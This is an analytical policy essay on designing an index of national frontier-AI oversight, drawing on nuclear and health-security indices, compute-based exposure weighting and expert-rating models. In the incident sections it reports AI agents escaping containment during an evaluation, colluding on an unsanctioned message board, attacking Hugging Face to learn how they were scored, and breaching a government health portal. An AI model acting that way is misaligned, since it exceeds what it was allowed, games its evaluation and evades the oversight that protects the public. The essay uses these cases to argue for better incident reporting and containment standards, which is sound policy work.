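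Later events suggest that the summits mattered more than the index. NTI continued to publish the index, but the number of countries with material has stayed at 22. In 2023 their median score fell by 2.5 points, the first fall since the index began. According to NTI (2025), attention to nuclear security is at its lowest in decades, and lower-level officials now handle the subject. This evidence is imperfect, because Russia invaded Ukraine in the meantime and the countries that still have material include all the nuclear-armed states, which were never likely to give it up. Still, if the index could drive reform on its own, it should have done more to prevent the decline.

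However, NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security* reports that countries in the Global South without weapons-usable material raised their median score by 3.5 points between 2020 and 2023. Progress is evidently possible without summits, though the index may not have caused this improvement.

Critics have questioned the index's method since the first edition, which Kulkarni, Iyer-Mitra and colleagues reviewed for an Indian research institute in *NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index*. They called the methodology's scope narrow because secrecy forced the index's researchers to rely on open sources and to use proxy estimates for Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. One of the reviewers, Ruhee Neog, now directs the institute and sat on NTI's 2026 panel. Including a critic is sensible, but the panel still can't read regulations that a government keeps secret.

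A government could also object to the value judgements in the formula. The 2026 edition added indicators on whether a country reprocesses spent fuel, which separates out plutonium, or uses plutonium-based fuel. NTI considers the largest reprocessing programmes a significant and unnecessary risk. France, the world leader in reprocessing, might reply that reprocessing is a legitimate energy policy and that a security index should measure only how well a country guards its plutonium. NTI has the better argument, because material that nobody produces can't be stolen, but scoring a country's fuel choices is less neutral than scoring its physical security.

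### How far frontier AI resembles fissile material

Fissile material is easier to count, but the figures are still approximate. Countries don't declare everything, especially what is in their weapons, so NTI's researchers combine official declarations with outside estimates and sort countries into broad bands. They do the same for sites, because many governments don't publish how many they have or where the sites are. Approximate figures for computing power, developers or some other aspect of frontier AI could therefore still be useful in an index.

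A much bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. A good inventory will reveal a theft of plutonium, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. NTI assigns nuclear material to the country where it is located, even if another country owns it. A frontier model, however, may belong to a company in one country, run in data centres in several others and, if its weights are public, be stored on computers almost anywhere. Separate rankings would therefore work for AI only if they grouped countries by which ones train frontier models, not by which ones have copies.

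The nuclear field also changes much more slowly than AI. Global stocks of highly enriched uranium fell by only 6% between the 2023 and 2026 editions, so publishing every three years does little harm. Three years is far too long for frontier AI, where a government may have to act within days of a release, as with Claude Fable 5. A national AI index would need updating at least every few months, and spending three and a half months checking facts with governments would seriously delay it.

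Private companies run many nuclear plants as well as AI laboratories, so private ownership alone doesn't make the comparison invalid. A more important difference is that nuclear operators normally need a government licence, which gives researchers a set of legal conditions to score, while California's SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to get one.

Treaties also give NTI a partial advantage. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires countries to protect civilian material, but 47 countries have not yet ratified it, and most nuclear material falls outside such rules. In 2014 NTI's president, Joan Rohlfing, compared this to an aviation system that regulated only 15% of planes. Frontier AI has no equivalent security treaty, so an index would have to rely more on national law.

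The analogy fails most clearly on loss of control. Unlike plutonium, an AI agent can exploit weaknesses in the systems meant to contain it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation, and NTI cites the attack as a reason for nuclear sites to check their cybersecurity every year. Indicators of physical protection, staff vetting and cybersecurity could help measure how well a country's developers protect model weights from theft, but separate indicators would have to cover the models' behaviour.

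There is also no agreed standard of adequate security for frontier AI. The nuclear standard is imperfect too, since the IAEA has not updated its main guidance in 15 years and there are no internationally agreed numerical measures of performance. But NTI can still ask whether a regulator has set a design basis threat (an official description of the attackers a facility must be able to withstand) and whether anyone tests the defences. An AI index could include the same kinds of questions about model weights before countries agree on a common standard, such as which attackers developers must be able to stop, who decided that, and when an official last checked.

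## Whether index scores predict outcomes and change behaviour

Nobody can check the nuclear index against the disaster it concerns, but COVID-19 made it possible to test another NTI index. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, about two months before COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. The index scores 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The Economist Intelligence Unit scored the countries from public information, using 140 questions in six categories. The average score was about 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

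### The first comparisons with COVID-19

Early results looked bad for the index. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 OECD countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of 15 May 2020, then averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands, third in the index, came last, and New Zealand, 35th in the index worldwide, came first. The rank correlation between preparedness and performance was −0.41, so countries rated better prepared tended to do worse.

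This comparison was crude and didn't adjust for age, wealth or the date the virus arrived. The data were also patchy, with recovery rates of 0.45% for the United Kingdom and 124% for New Zealand that can only reflect how the two countries kept records. But bad records don't explain the whole result, because the United Kingdom would have come only about 28th even with the best recovery rank of all 36 countries.

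Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared index scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Even after adjusting for age, they found no significant association between a country's index score and its death rate, which was about 10% higher for each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over. They also tested whether the index predicted how soon 26 countries found their first case. Air travel from China explained most of the variation, and adding the index explained very little more.

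### Why the choice of outcome changed the answer

Preparedness includes the ability to count deaths. Countries with good laboratories and death records find COVID-19 deaths that countries with weaker systems miss, so they look worse in comparisons of reported deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues estimated that high-income countries had recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa had recorded about 9% (*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, 2024).

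They then ran the same comparison with three different outcomes, covering the first 300 days of each country's epidemic and adjusting for national income each time:

| Outcome | Difference in deaths when a country's index score is 10% higher |
|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% more |
| Estimated deaths, including those nobody recorded | 7% fewer |
| Estimated deaths, adjusted for age | 10% fewer |

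Correcting for unrecorded deaths reverses the result. Adjusting for age strengthens the new result slightly, because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. The age-adjusted figure is only borderline significant, with a confidence interval that runs from no difference to about 20% fewer deaths.

Timing mattered too, since the virus reached some well-connected rich countries early. *The Global Health Security Index: Another Look* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that across the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between scores and death rates was +0.52 at first, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* also attributes the early paradox largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

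The best-known evidence that index scores predict outcomes comes from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They took each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, and divided them by the number it would have had if COVID-19 had killed people of each age at the American rate. The correlation with the index was +0.11 before this age adjustment, too weak to distinguish from zero, and −0.39 after it. With income held constant, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower. At that rate, a country 20 points ahead of another would have a ratio about 0.84 lower, a difference equal to nearly half the world average of 1.79.

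### How far to trust the protective result

The excess deaths in that analysis came only from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead, the association disappeared. They point out that those models rely more on reported deaths, which is a reasonable objection. But many countries have incomplete death records, so every global estimate fills gaps with a statistical model. If a model estimates a country's deaths partly from the quality of its institutions, that could create some of the association. NTI, which publishes the index, also had a stake in the result, and its own researchers helped lead the analysis, according to its *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality*.

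Three other teams reached different answers. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) separated infections from deaths per infection. *The Global Health Security Index* (Boyd, Baker and Wilson) analysed islands separately, because they can close their borders more easily. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared countries at similar levels of economic development.

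| Test | Countries | Outcome | Controls | Result for higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey and colleagues | 36 | Average rank on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, May 2020 | None | Worse |
| Haider and colleagues | Worldwide | Reported deaths per million to July 2020 | Share aged 65 and over, among others | No difference |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Estimated infections, and deaths per infection, to September 2021 | Income and population density for both; also season and altitude for infections, and age, weight and smoking for deaths | No meaningful difference |
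| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Age-adjusted excess deaths, 2020–21 | Income | Fewer deaths |
| Boyd and colleagues | 142 non-islands, 47 islands | Age-adjusted excess deaths, 2020–21 | Income, corruption | Fewer deaths, but no difference among islands |
| Jang and colleagues | 59 | Excess deaths relative to expected deaths, 2020–24 | Separate analyses of advanced and emerging economies | Fewer deaths in 2020–21, but a weaker link within each group |

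The reversed result looks like an artefact of bad outcome data. The protective result is plausible but unsettled. Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME estimates but found no meaningful association. They found that trust in government, trust between people and low corruption were associated with fewer infections. Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues argue in *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* that economic inequality predicted bad outcomes where preparedness measures did not.

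Even if the protective association is real, much of it may reflect how well a state works in general. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, the sub-indicator for government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio, stronger than that of the whole index. The correlation was only −0.12 for the indicator on rehearsing emergency plans and −0.03 for the one on running an emergency operation. An index like this can correlate with outcomes across 183 countries by separating strong states from weak ones, yet be little help in comparing two strong states. The United States ranked first in the index but had only the 41st-lowest death ratio among 57 high-income countries. An error of that size in an AI index would matter most for the few countries with frontier developers.

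Rose, Paterra and colleagues, from the health index's own team, defend it in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security* by comparing it to an inventory of fire alarms and evacuation drills, which can't show whether people will leave the building when the alarm rings. New Zealand reportedly chose a strategy that avoided straining the weak parts of its health system, while the United States had many capacities and used them badly. The defence is fair, but if publishers can always blame leaders for failing to use their country's capacities, no outcome could count against an index. To make an index testable, publishers would need to specify in advance what a bad score should lead to.

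The same analysis shows the risk of judging single indicators by their correlations. Rose and colleagues found that countries with better scores for rehearsing their response plans had slightly more excess deaths, but the rehearsals presumably didn't cause them. The team had selected indicators from a long list by statistical significance, which tends to produce some odd results.

### Evidence that governments respond to rankings

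An index can be useful without predicting anything if it gets governments to act. The evidence for this is better outside the nuclear field. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by number*, studied the US government's annual Trafficking in Persons Report, which grades other countries' efforts against human trafficking. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime when the report covered them, and also when it put them on its "watch list". However, the United States can withhold some kinds of aid from the worst performers, a penalty that a think tank publishing an AI index could not impose. The finding is also about new laws, which may or may not lead to prosecutions.

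The World Bank's Doing Business ranking scored countries on how easy their rules made it to start, run and close a business. It carried no formal penalty, although many of the ranked countries borrowed from the bank. According to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, the total score combined ten areas of regulation, with data from people such as lawyers, accountants and freight forwarders.

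The bank began publishing the underlying data in 2001 but did not rank countries until several years later, so researchers can examine what the ranks added. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found that reforms accelerated once the bank publicised the ranks. Deregulation was in fashion anyway, so this correlation is not conclusive. They therefore ran an experiment that varied the information they gave to professional investors, and found that a country's rank changed how investors judged opportunities there, which gives governments a practical reason to care about it. In India, officials from several agencies worked to improve the country's rank, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi used similar comparisons to put pressure on officials around the country.

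Some governments pursued the rank itself. World Bank staff had defended the single Doing Business ranking in 2005 by writing that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". The following year King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010. Doshi and colleagues conclude that states chose reforms strategically to move up. Such reforms can still be useful, since quicker company registration helps businesses whatever the minister's motive. But a minister who wants a better rank has little reason to fix a problem the index doesn't measure, and may weaken a useful rule because the index counts it as a burden.

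The Doing Business ranking also became worth manipulating. In August 2020 the World Bank paused publication because of irregularities in the data, which turned out to affect China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the bank and reported in September 2021 that staff, under pressure from bank leaders, had changed China's data for the 2018 edition, raising its rank from 85th to 78th. When the changes were made, the bank was seeking more capital from its member governments, including China's. The bank's chief executive in that period disputed the findings, but the bank ended Doing Business the same month the report came out.

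An influential AI index would face both problems. A government could open a small institute and sign a declaration for far less than it costs to test frontier models properly. Publishers that depend on money or cooperation from the states they score would also have a reason to be lenient with the most powerful states, which have the most frontier AI to oversee.

### Testing an AI index without a catastrophe

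Researchers could test the health index against COVID-19 outcomes, but they can't test an AI index that way until an AI catastrophe happens. Even then they may not be able to, because only a handful of countries host frontier developers, too few for the statistics used on the health index.

Researchers can instead compare scores with smaller, more common harms. Boyd, Wilson and a colleague did this for the health index in 2020, using data from before the pandemic. They reported that a score ten points higher was associated with a 4.8% decrease in the share of deaths caused by communicable diseases. Researchers could likewise compare AI scores with losses from AI-enabled fraud. This would be cheap, but a government that is good at stopping fraud may not know what is happening inside a frontier developer.

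Real incidents are a closer test because they show how soon officials learned of a problem and what they could do about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

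The breach is relevant to indicators of incident reporting and cross-border warning. An index should record whether Australia requires foreign developers to tell its government about incidents, and by what deadline, and whether American officials must pass on reports that concern other countries. Neither Australia's ninth place in the AI readiness index nor its AI safety institute guaranteed an early warning. One incident doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong, but it does suggest that researchers could measure, for each incident, how many days the developer took to discover it and how many more passed before the government first heard of it. They should record the two delays separately, because poor monitoring can cause the first and weak reporting rules can cause the second.

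In the other case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. The relevant indicators are whether the state sets containment standards for companies' internal tests, whether an official can halt a test, and whether public investigators can get the records that METR examined.

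Subtracting points for each such incident would be unreliable because incident counts, like reported COVID-19 deaths, depend on detection and disclosure. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A developer that had disclosed none would look safer, even if it had not looked for any. It is also unclear how to count incidents and which country to count them against. An attack by 700 agents could count as one incident or as many, and the Medicare breach could count against Australia, where the harm occurred, or the United States, where the developer is based.

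Epidemiologists could correct for missing deaths by comparing total deaths with those in a normal year. AI incidents have no such baseline, but a method that ecologists use to count animals might help. Suppose developers report 24 incidents to a regulator, victims separately report 15, and six appear on both lists. Then the estimated total is

24 × 15 ÷ 6 = 60

although the two lists together contain only 33 different incidents. The estimate assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. In practice, conspicuous incidents would tend to appear on both, so the true total would probably be higher. Incidents that an agent managed to hide from everybody would be on neither list.

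Deducting points for incidents would also give governments and companies a reason not to report them, much as a valuable rank gave the World Bank's leaders a reason to pressure its staff. Giving credit for prompt reports is safer, but a developer could then file dozens of trivial ones to look diligent. Someone would still have to compare a sample of the reports with the developer's internal logs.

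## Weighting countries by frontier compute and developers

A world average of national scores usually counts each country once, so Iceland affects it as much as the United States does. This makes the average misleading for catastrophic risk from frontier AI, because most governments have no frontier developer to oversee. If 100 of those governments adopted excellent rules for frontier training runs, the average would rise sharply, but the danger would stay about the same because no such runs take place on their territory. Equal weighting does suit a study of global norms, since states join treaties one at a time and a person wronged by an algorithm in Uruguay has the same claim to a remedy as a person in California.

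An index can correct for this by weighting countries by exposure, meaning how much of the activity that could cause a catastrophe takes place under each country's jurisdiction. Nobody measures exposure directly, so an index has to use a substitute. The available ones are computing power (compute), notable models and the home countries of developers, and they produce rather different weights.

### Where the compute and the developers are

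The newest estimates of compute come from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. It estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that Epoch relied mainly on customs records, which are informative because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78%. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are less powerful, so an index that counted chips instead of computing power would nearly double China's weight.

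The Chinese figures are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data in its chart of AI computing clusters as lower bounds.

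Counts of data centres are less useful for weighting countries. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China, but warns that the count ignores their size and computing capacity. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of the 60 largest AI data centres. These 60 and a few others, some still under construction, represent only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

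Stanford HAI counts models using Epoch's hand-picked list of notable ones. Of 95 released in 2025, it links 50 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. A model counts for every country where one of its authors' institutions is based, so some may count twice. The British figure looks low given that Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and shows how much a country's total can depend on where a researcher assigns a multinational company.

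No official list of frontier developers exists, but the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 are a reasonable stand-in. If DeepMind counts as American, the four measures compare as follows:

| Measure | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | Under 25%, including other American owners |
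| Notable models, 2025 | 53% | 32% | About 16% |
| Graded developers, July 2026 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The United States comes first on all four measures, but China's share ranges from a twentieth to a third. China's share of compute probably understates its exposure. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI, even though Chinese developers had a small share of the world's chips.

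Total compute also includes compute that frontier developers don't use, which is most of it, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) indicates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, perhaps a tenth of the world's total at the time, and only about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training.

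The compute that developers use to train frontier models would be a better measure. The writer Dror Poleg totals it from Epoch's model database, dividing a model's compute equally among its home countries when it has several, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. This measure has gaps too, since American developers increasingly withhold their training details. It also leaves out the compute that runs finished models, which an agent would be using if it got out of control inside a company.

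### Chips in a country and chips its companies own

*人工智能计算主权*, a paper on compute sovereignty from Oxford and Aalto universities, distinguishes three things that people often confuse: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

China's share of AI compute depends on whether it is measured by ownership or location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about half of China's share by location. Smuggling probably explains much of the gap, because the ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips. The world total was then about 20 million H100-equivalents, so adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise the Chinese share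 to more than 8%. Neither measure includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

In Epoch AI's data, the American share is 72% by location and 71% by ownership, but the two figures cover different chips. The ownership figure counts only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and includes their data centres abroad.

Those foreign data centres give the US government a second legal route, because international law lets a state claim jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, wherever they operate, as well as over what happens on its territory. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects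 with reported AI uses, the American share of investment value was 56%.

These figures are rough because data collection ended in 2024, Chinese projects are under-represented, and projects with no identifiable operator make up 36% of the value. If American companies run half of the 18% of compute that lies outside both the United States and China, the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 81% of the world's total. Richardson and colleagues caution that actual control would also depend on enforcement power, the companies' cooperation and international agreements.

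Suppose an American developer trains a model in a Norwegian data centre operated by another American company. Norway can send inspectors or cut the power, while the United States can order both companies to stop. Assigning all the exposure to Norway would hold it responsible for a developer it has little power over, but assigning it none would ignore its power over the data centre. The case is realistic, since Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their compute from other companies. An index could record exposure by headquarters and by location separately, and assess the headquarters state's power over releases and the location state's power to shut machines down.

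### Four ways to use exposure

Suppose three states host all the world's frontier AI. State A has 75% of the exposure and scores 50 out of 100 on frontier oversight, State B has 20% and scores 40, and State C has 5% and scores 90.

**Separate rankings.** Like the nuclear index, an AI index could rank heavily exposed states apart from the rest. With a cut-off at 10% of exposure, A would rank above B in one table and C would appear in another, so nobody could cite C as a model for A. Separate tables are easy to understand and need only rough data. But the nuclear index can set its cut-off at a kilogram of bomb material, and no amount of compute marks a comparable threshold. A state just below the cut-off would also escape comparison with similar states just above it.

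**A weighted world average.** Here each state's score counts in proportion to its exposure:

weighted average = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is a state's exposure and s is its oversight score. For the three states the weights add up to 1, so the result is

(0.75 × 50) + (0.20 × 40) + (0.05 × 90) = 37.5 + 8 + 4.5 = 50

The plain average is (50 + 40 + 90) ÷ 3 = 60. It is ten points higher because C's score of 90 gets a third of the weight, although C hosts very little to oversee.

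Ten more points for A would raise the weighted average by 7.5, and ten more for C would raise it by 0.5. Either gain would raise the plain average by 3.3. A accounts for 37.5 of the 50 points missing from the weighted average, B for 12 and C for 0.5, even though B has the lowest score.

All this assumes that risk rises in proportion to exposure and falls in proportion to oversight, which is a big simplification. If C's score fell from 90 to zero, the weighted average would fall by only 4.5 points, yet a single developer in C might cause a catastrophe.

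**A higher standard for more exposed states.** An index could require higher scores from more exposed countries, say 90 for A, 70 for B and 40 for C. A would then fall short by 40 points and B by 30, while C would exceed its requirement by 50. This turns the AGILE Index's principle that governance should match development into a formula that can detect a mismatch. Unlike a world average, it also gives each government a target. However, the required scores are hard to justify, and lowering A's from 90 to 75 would give B the larger shortfall.

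A chart can show exposure on one axis and oversight on the other without combining them into a single score. A reader can see at once that country A has high exposure and middling oversight. The exposure axis would need a logarithmic scale, with each step a tenfold increase, because otherwise nearly every country would cluster at the bottom. A chart gets less press because it produces no ranking, but nobody has to decide how good oversight must be to make up for a given amount of danger.

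The chart seems the best of the four for publication, because readers can apply their own weights. The weighted average is more useful to a funder or diplomat deciding where to work.

### The calculation with real compute shares

The next calculation uses real weights, taken from Epoch's shares by location: 72% for the United States, 10% for China and 18% for the other 193 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index combined. The oversight scores have to be invented. The example assumes 50 for both the United States and China, to avoid favouring either, and 20 for every other country. The last column uses shares of notable models as weights instead.

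| | Plain average | Weighted by compute | Weighted by notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| World score | 20.3 | 44.6 | 45.3 |
| United States gains ten points | +0.05 | +7.2 | +5.3 |
| China gains ten points | +0.05 | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| All 193 others gain ten points | +9.9 | +1.8 | +1.6 |

In an unweighted average, the United States and China together make up about 1% of the result, so a campaign that improved oversight everywhere except in the two countries that matter most would appear to be a great success.

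The two weighted totals are close only because the example gives the United States and China equal scores. The choice of weight matters more when a country's score changes. With compute as the weight, a ten-point improvement in the United States' score raises the total about seven times as much as the same improvement in China's, but with notable models as the weight, it raises the total less than twice as much. An index publisher should therefore show results for several measures of exposure.

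The table also doesn't account for how hard it is to raise each country's score. Ten points might be far easier to gain in one country than in the other, so a funder with good contacts in Beijing and none in Washington could reasonably ignore the ratio.

### Open models and misuse from anywhere

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it in any country with suitable computers, so exposure is no longer limited to the developer's country. Stanford HAI found that unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, after access through an API, which lets customers use a model hosted on the developer's servers.

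The last good chance to catch a dangerous open model is before release, in the developer's home country, which is a reason to give more weight to countries where developers publish open models. An exposure measure based on the AGILE Index's count of influential open models would put China first, while one based on compute gives it a tenth of the total weight.

Misuse is harder to fit into exposure weights because it can come from any country. Someone planning an attack with an AI system doesn't need a frontier developer nearby, and may deliberately work from a country with weak policing. The location of large data centres is a poor guide to where such people are. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* cites researchers who counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them, in only 33 countries. People in other countries can still use a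 model over the internet.

Exposure weights should therefore apply only to indicators that concern developers, such as tests before release and the power to stop a training run. Equal or population weights would make more sense for police work, laboratory security and emergency plans. If half of the index used exposure weights and half used equal weights, and the three invented states had the same scores on both halves, the world score would be 55. Ten more points for C would then raise the world score by 1.9 points instead of 0.5, and ten more for A would raise it by 5.4.

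### States that make the chips

Stanford HAI's list of notable models for 2025 includes none from Taiwan, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip. The fast memory those chips need comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. An exposure weight based on developers would be close to zero for Taiwan, although an interruption to chip production there would slow frontier AI everywhere.

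This is a good objection to using exposure as a general measure of importance, but a weaker one to using it as a weight for oversight. Taiwan's leverage affects future capacity, since chips that customers already have keep running, and it doesn't let Taiwanese officials see what a model in Tennessee can do. A separate indicator of supply-chain leverage would fit better than a larger weight for Taiwan.

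Such an indicator would have to avoid treating a factory as proof of government power. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish activities on a country's territory from those linked to companies headquartered there. Vietnam hosts four positions in the AI supply chain but its firms are linked to only one, while Switzerland hosts one and its firms are linked to nine. They point out that neither connection alone establishes government control.

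### Fast change and fairness to host countries

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and warned that national shares may change dramatically as chips improve and production grows. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

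Fast growth in compute doesn't by itself change countries' shares, though. If the world's stock doubled and 78% of the added compute went to the United States, the American share would rise from 72% to 75%, and annual updates would be enough to track that. Developers are less predictable, because one new company or one surprisingly good model can change a small country's exposure within months.

A weighted average can also change when no government has done anything. In the example with real compute shares, suppose the American share rises to 78%, China's stays at 10% and everyone else's falls to 12%. The world score rises from 44.6 to 46.4 only because compute has moved from countries assumed to score 20 to one assumed to score 50. Statisticians who measure inflation deal with a similar problem by holding the basket of goods fixed. An index publisher could likewise compare two years using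 the first year's weights and report the effect of the change in weights separately.

Host governments would probably care most about fairness. A country that attracts an AI company gains jobs and tax revenue, and other countries gain useful products, so it seems perverse to lower the host's score for this. If hosting did lower a country's score, its government could also raise the score by letting a developer move to a state with weaker rules, which would make the world less safe.

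The weighted average and the two-axis chart avoid this problem, because a country keeps the same oversight score however many developers it has. Separate rankings avoid it too, though a newly exposed state would face tougher competition. Only the higher standard makes hosting count against a country, and comparison with other industries supports that standard. Few people think it unfair that a state with nuclear power stations needs a better nuclear regulator than a state without any. It would be unfair, however, to raise the standard for a state that hosts the machines but has no legal power over the foreign company that uses them.

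## Estimating oversight from expert judgements

A weighted index needs exposure weights and an oversight score for each country. Customs records and lists of models can supply the weights, but documents supply only part of the oversight score. A statute can show that a regulator has the power to halt a dangerous release, but not whether the regulator would use it when the developer threatens to sue and ministers worry about foreign competition. People who have watched the regulator at work may be able to judge this, so those compiling the index could ask several of them and combine their answers.

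Political scientists already use expert judgements to measure democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, covers 182 countries and has recruited over 5,000 experts (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*). Research assistants collect the facts that can be looked up, and experts judge the rest. For example, experts rate how free a country is from political killings by the state, which governments often conceal. They choose from five answers, ranging from systematic killings to none. Intermediate answers include that the authorities "somewhat" or "mostly" respect this freedom, and experts may interpret these words differently.

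### From categories to a score

A plain average treats "mostly" as meaning the same thing from every expert. V-Dem instead uses an ordinal item-response model, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability from their answers to questions of differing difficulty. In V-Dem's version, countries replace the pupils and experts the questions.

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, start from a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Each country has a true position on a continuous hidden scale. An expert perceives that position with some error, compares it with personal thresholds between the categories, and chooses the category it falls into. The probability that the expert chooses category k is

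Φ(τₖ − βz) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − βz)

- z is the country's true position, with 0 close to the average country.
- β is the expert's reliability. A high β means small errors, and a β near zero means that the ratings are almost pure noise.
- τₖ is the expert's threshold between category k and the next one up. The lowest threshold is minus infinity and the highest is plus infinity, so every perception falls into some category.
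- Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below x.

The first term is the chance that the expert chooses category k or lower. Subtracting the chance of k − 1 or lower leaves the chance of exactly k. Each expert has their own β and thresholds. Pemstein and colleagues write the thresholds as γ instead of τ.

Suppose two experts rate how likely a regulator is to halt a dangerous release, from 1 (almost certainly not) to 4 (almost certainly). The country's true position is z = 1, and both experts have β = 1. The lenient expert has thresholds at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the strict one at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The lenient expert's chance of choosing category 3 is Φ(1.5 − 1) − Φ(0.5 − 1), or 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. The full set of chances is:

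| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient expert | 7% | 24% | 38% | 31% |
| Strict expert | 31% | 38% | 24% | 7% |

The lenient expert will most likely answer 3 and the strict expert 2, but both answers mean the expert perceived a value between 0.5 and 1.5. Averaging would treat them as a disagreement. If the lenient expert rated one country 3 and the strict expert rated another 2, averaging would rank the first country higher, while a model that accounted for the experts' thresholds would rate the two about equal.

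An expert's reliability determines how much their ratings count. If a country moves from z = 0 to z = 2, the lenient expert's chance of giving it the top rating rises from 7% to 69%. For an expert with the same cut-offs on the hidden scale but errors five times as large (β = 0.2), the chance rises only from 38% to 54%, so a top rating from that expert is weak evidence about the country. *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018) studied expert ratings, including those of a Russia expert who considered Stalin's rule the period most free from political killings. The model gives such an expert little weight because their ratings contradict everyone else's.

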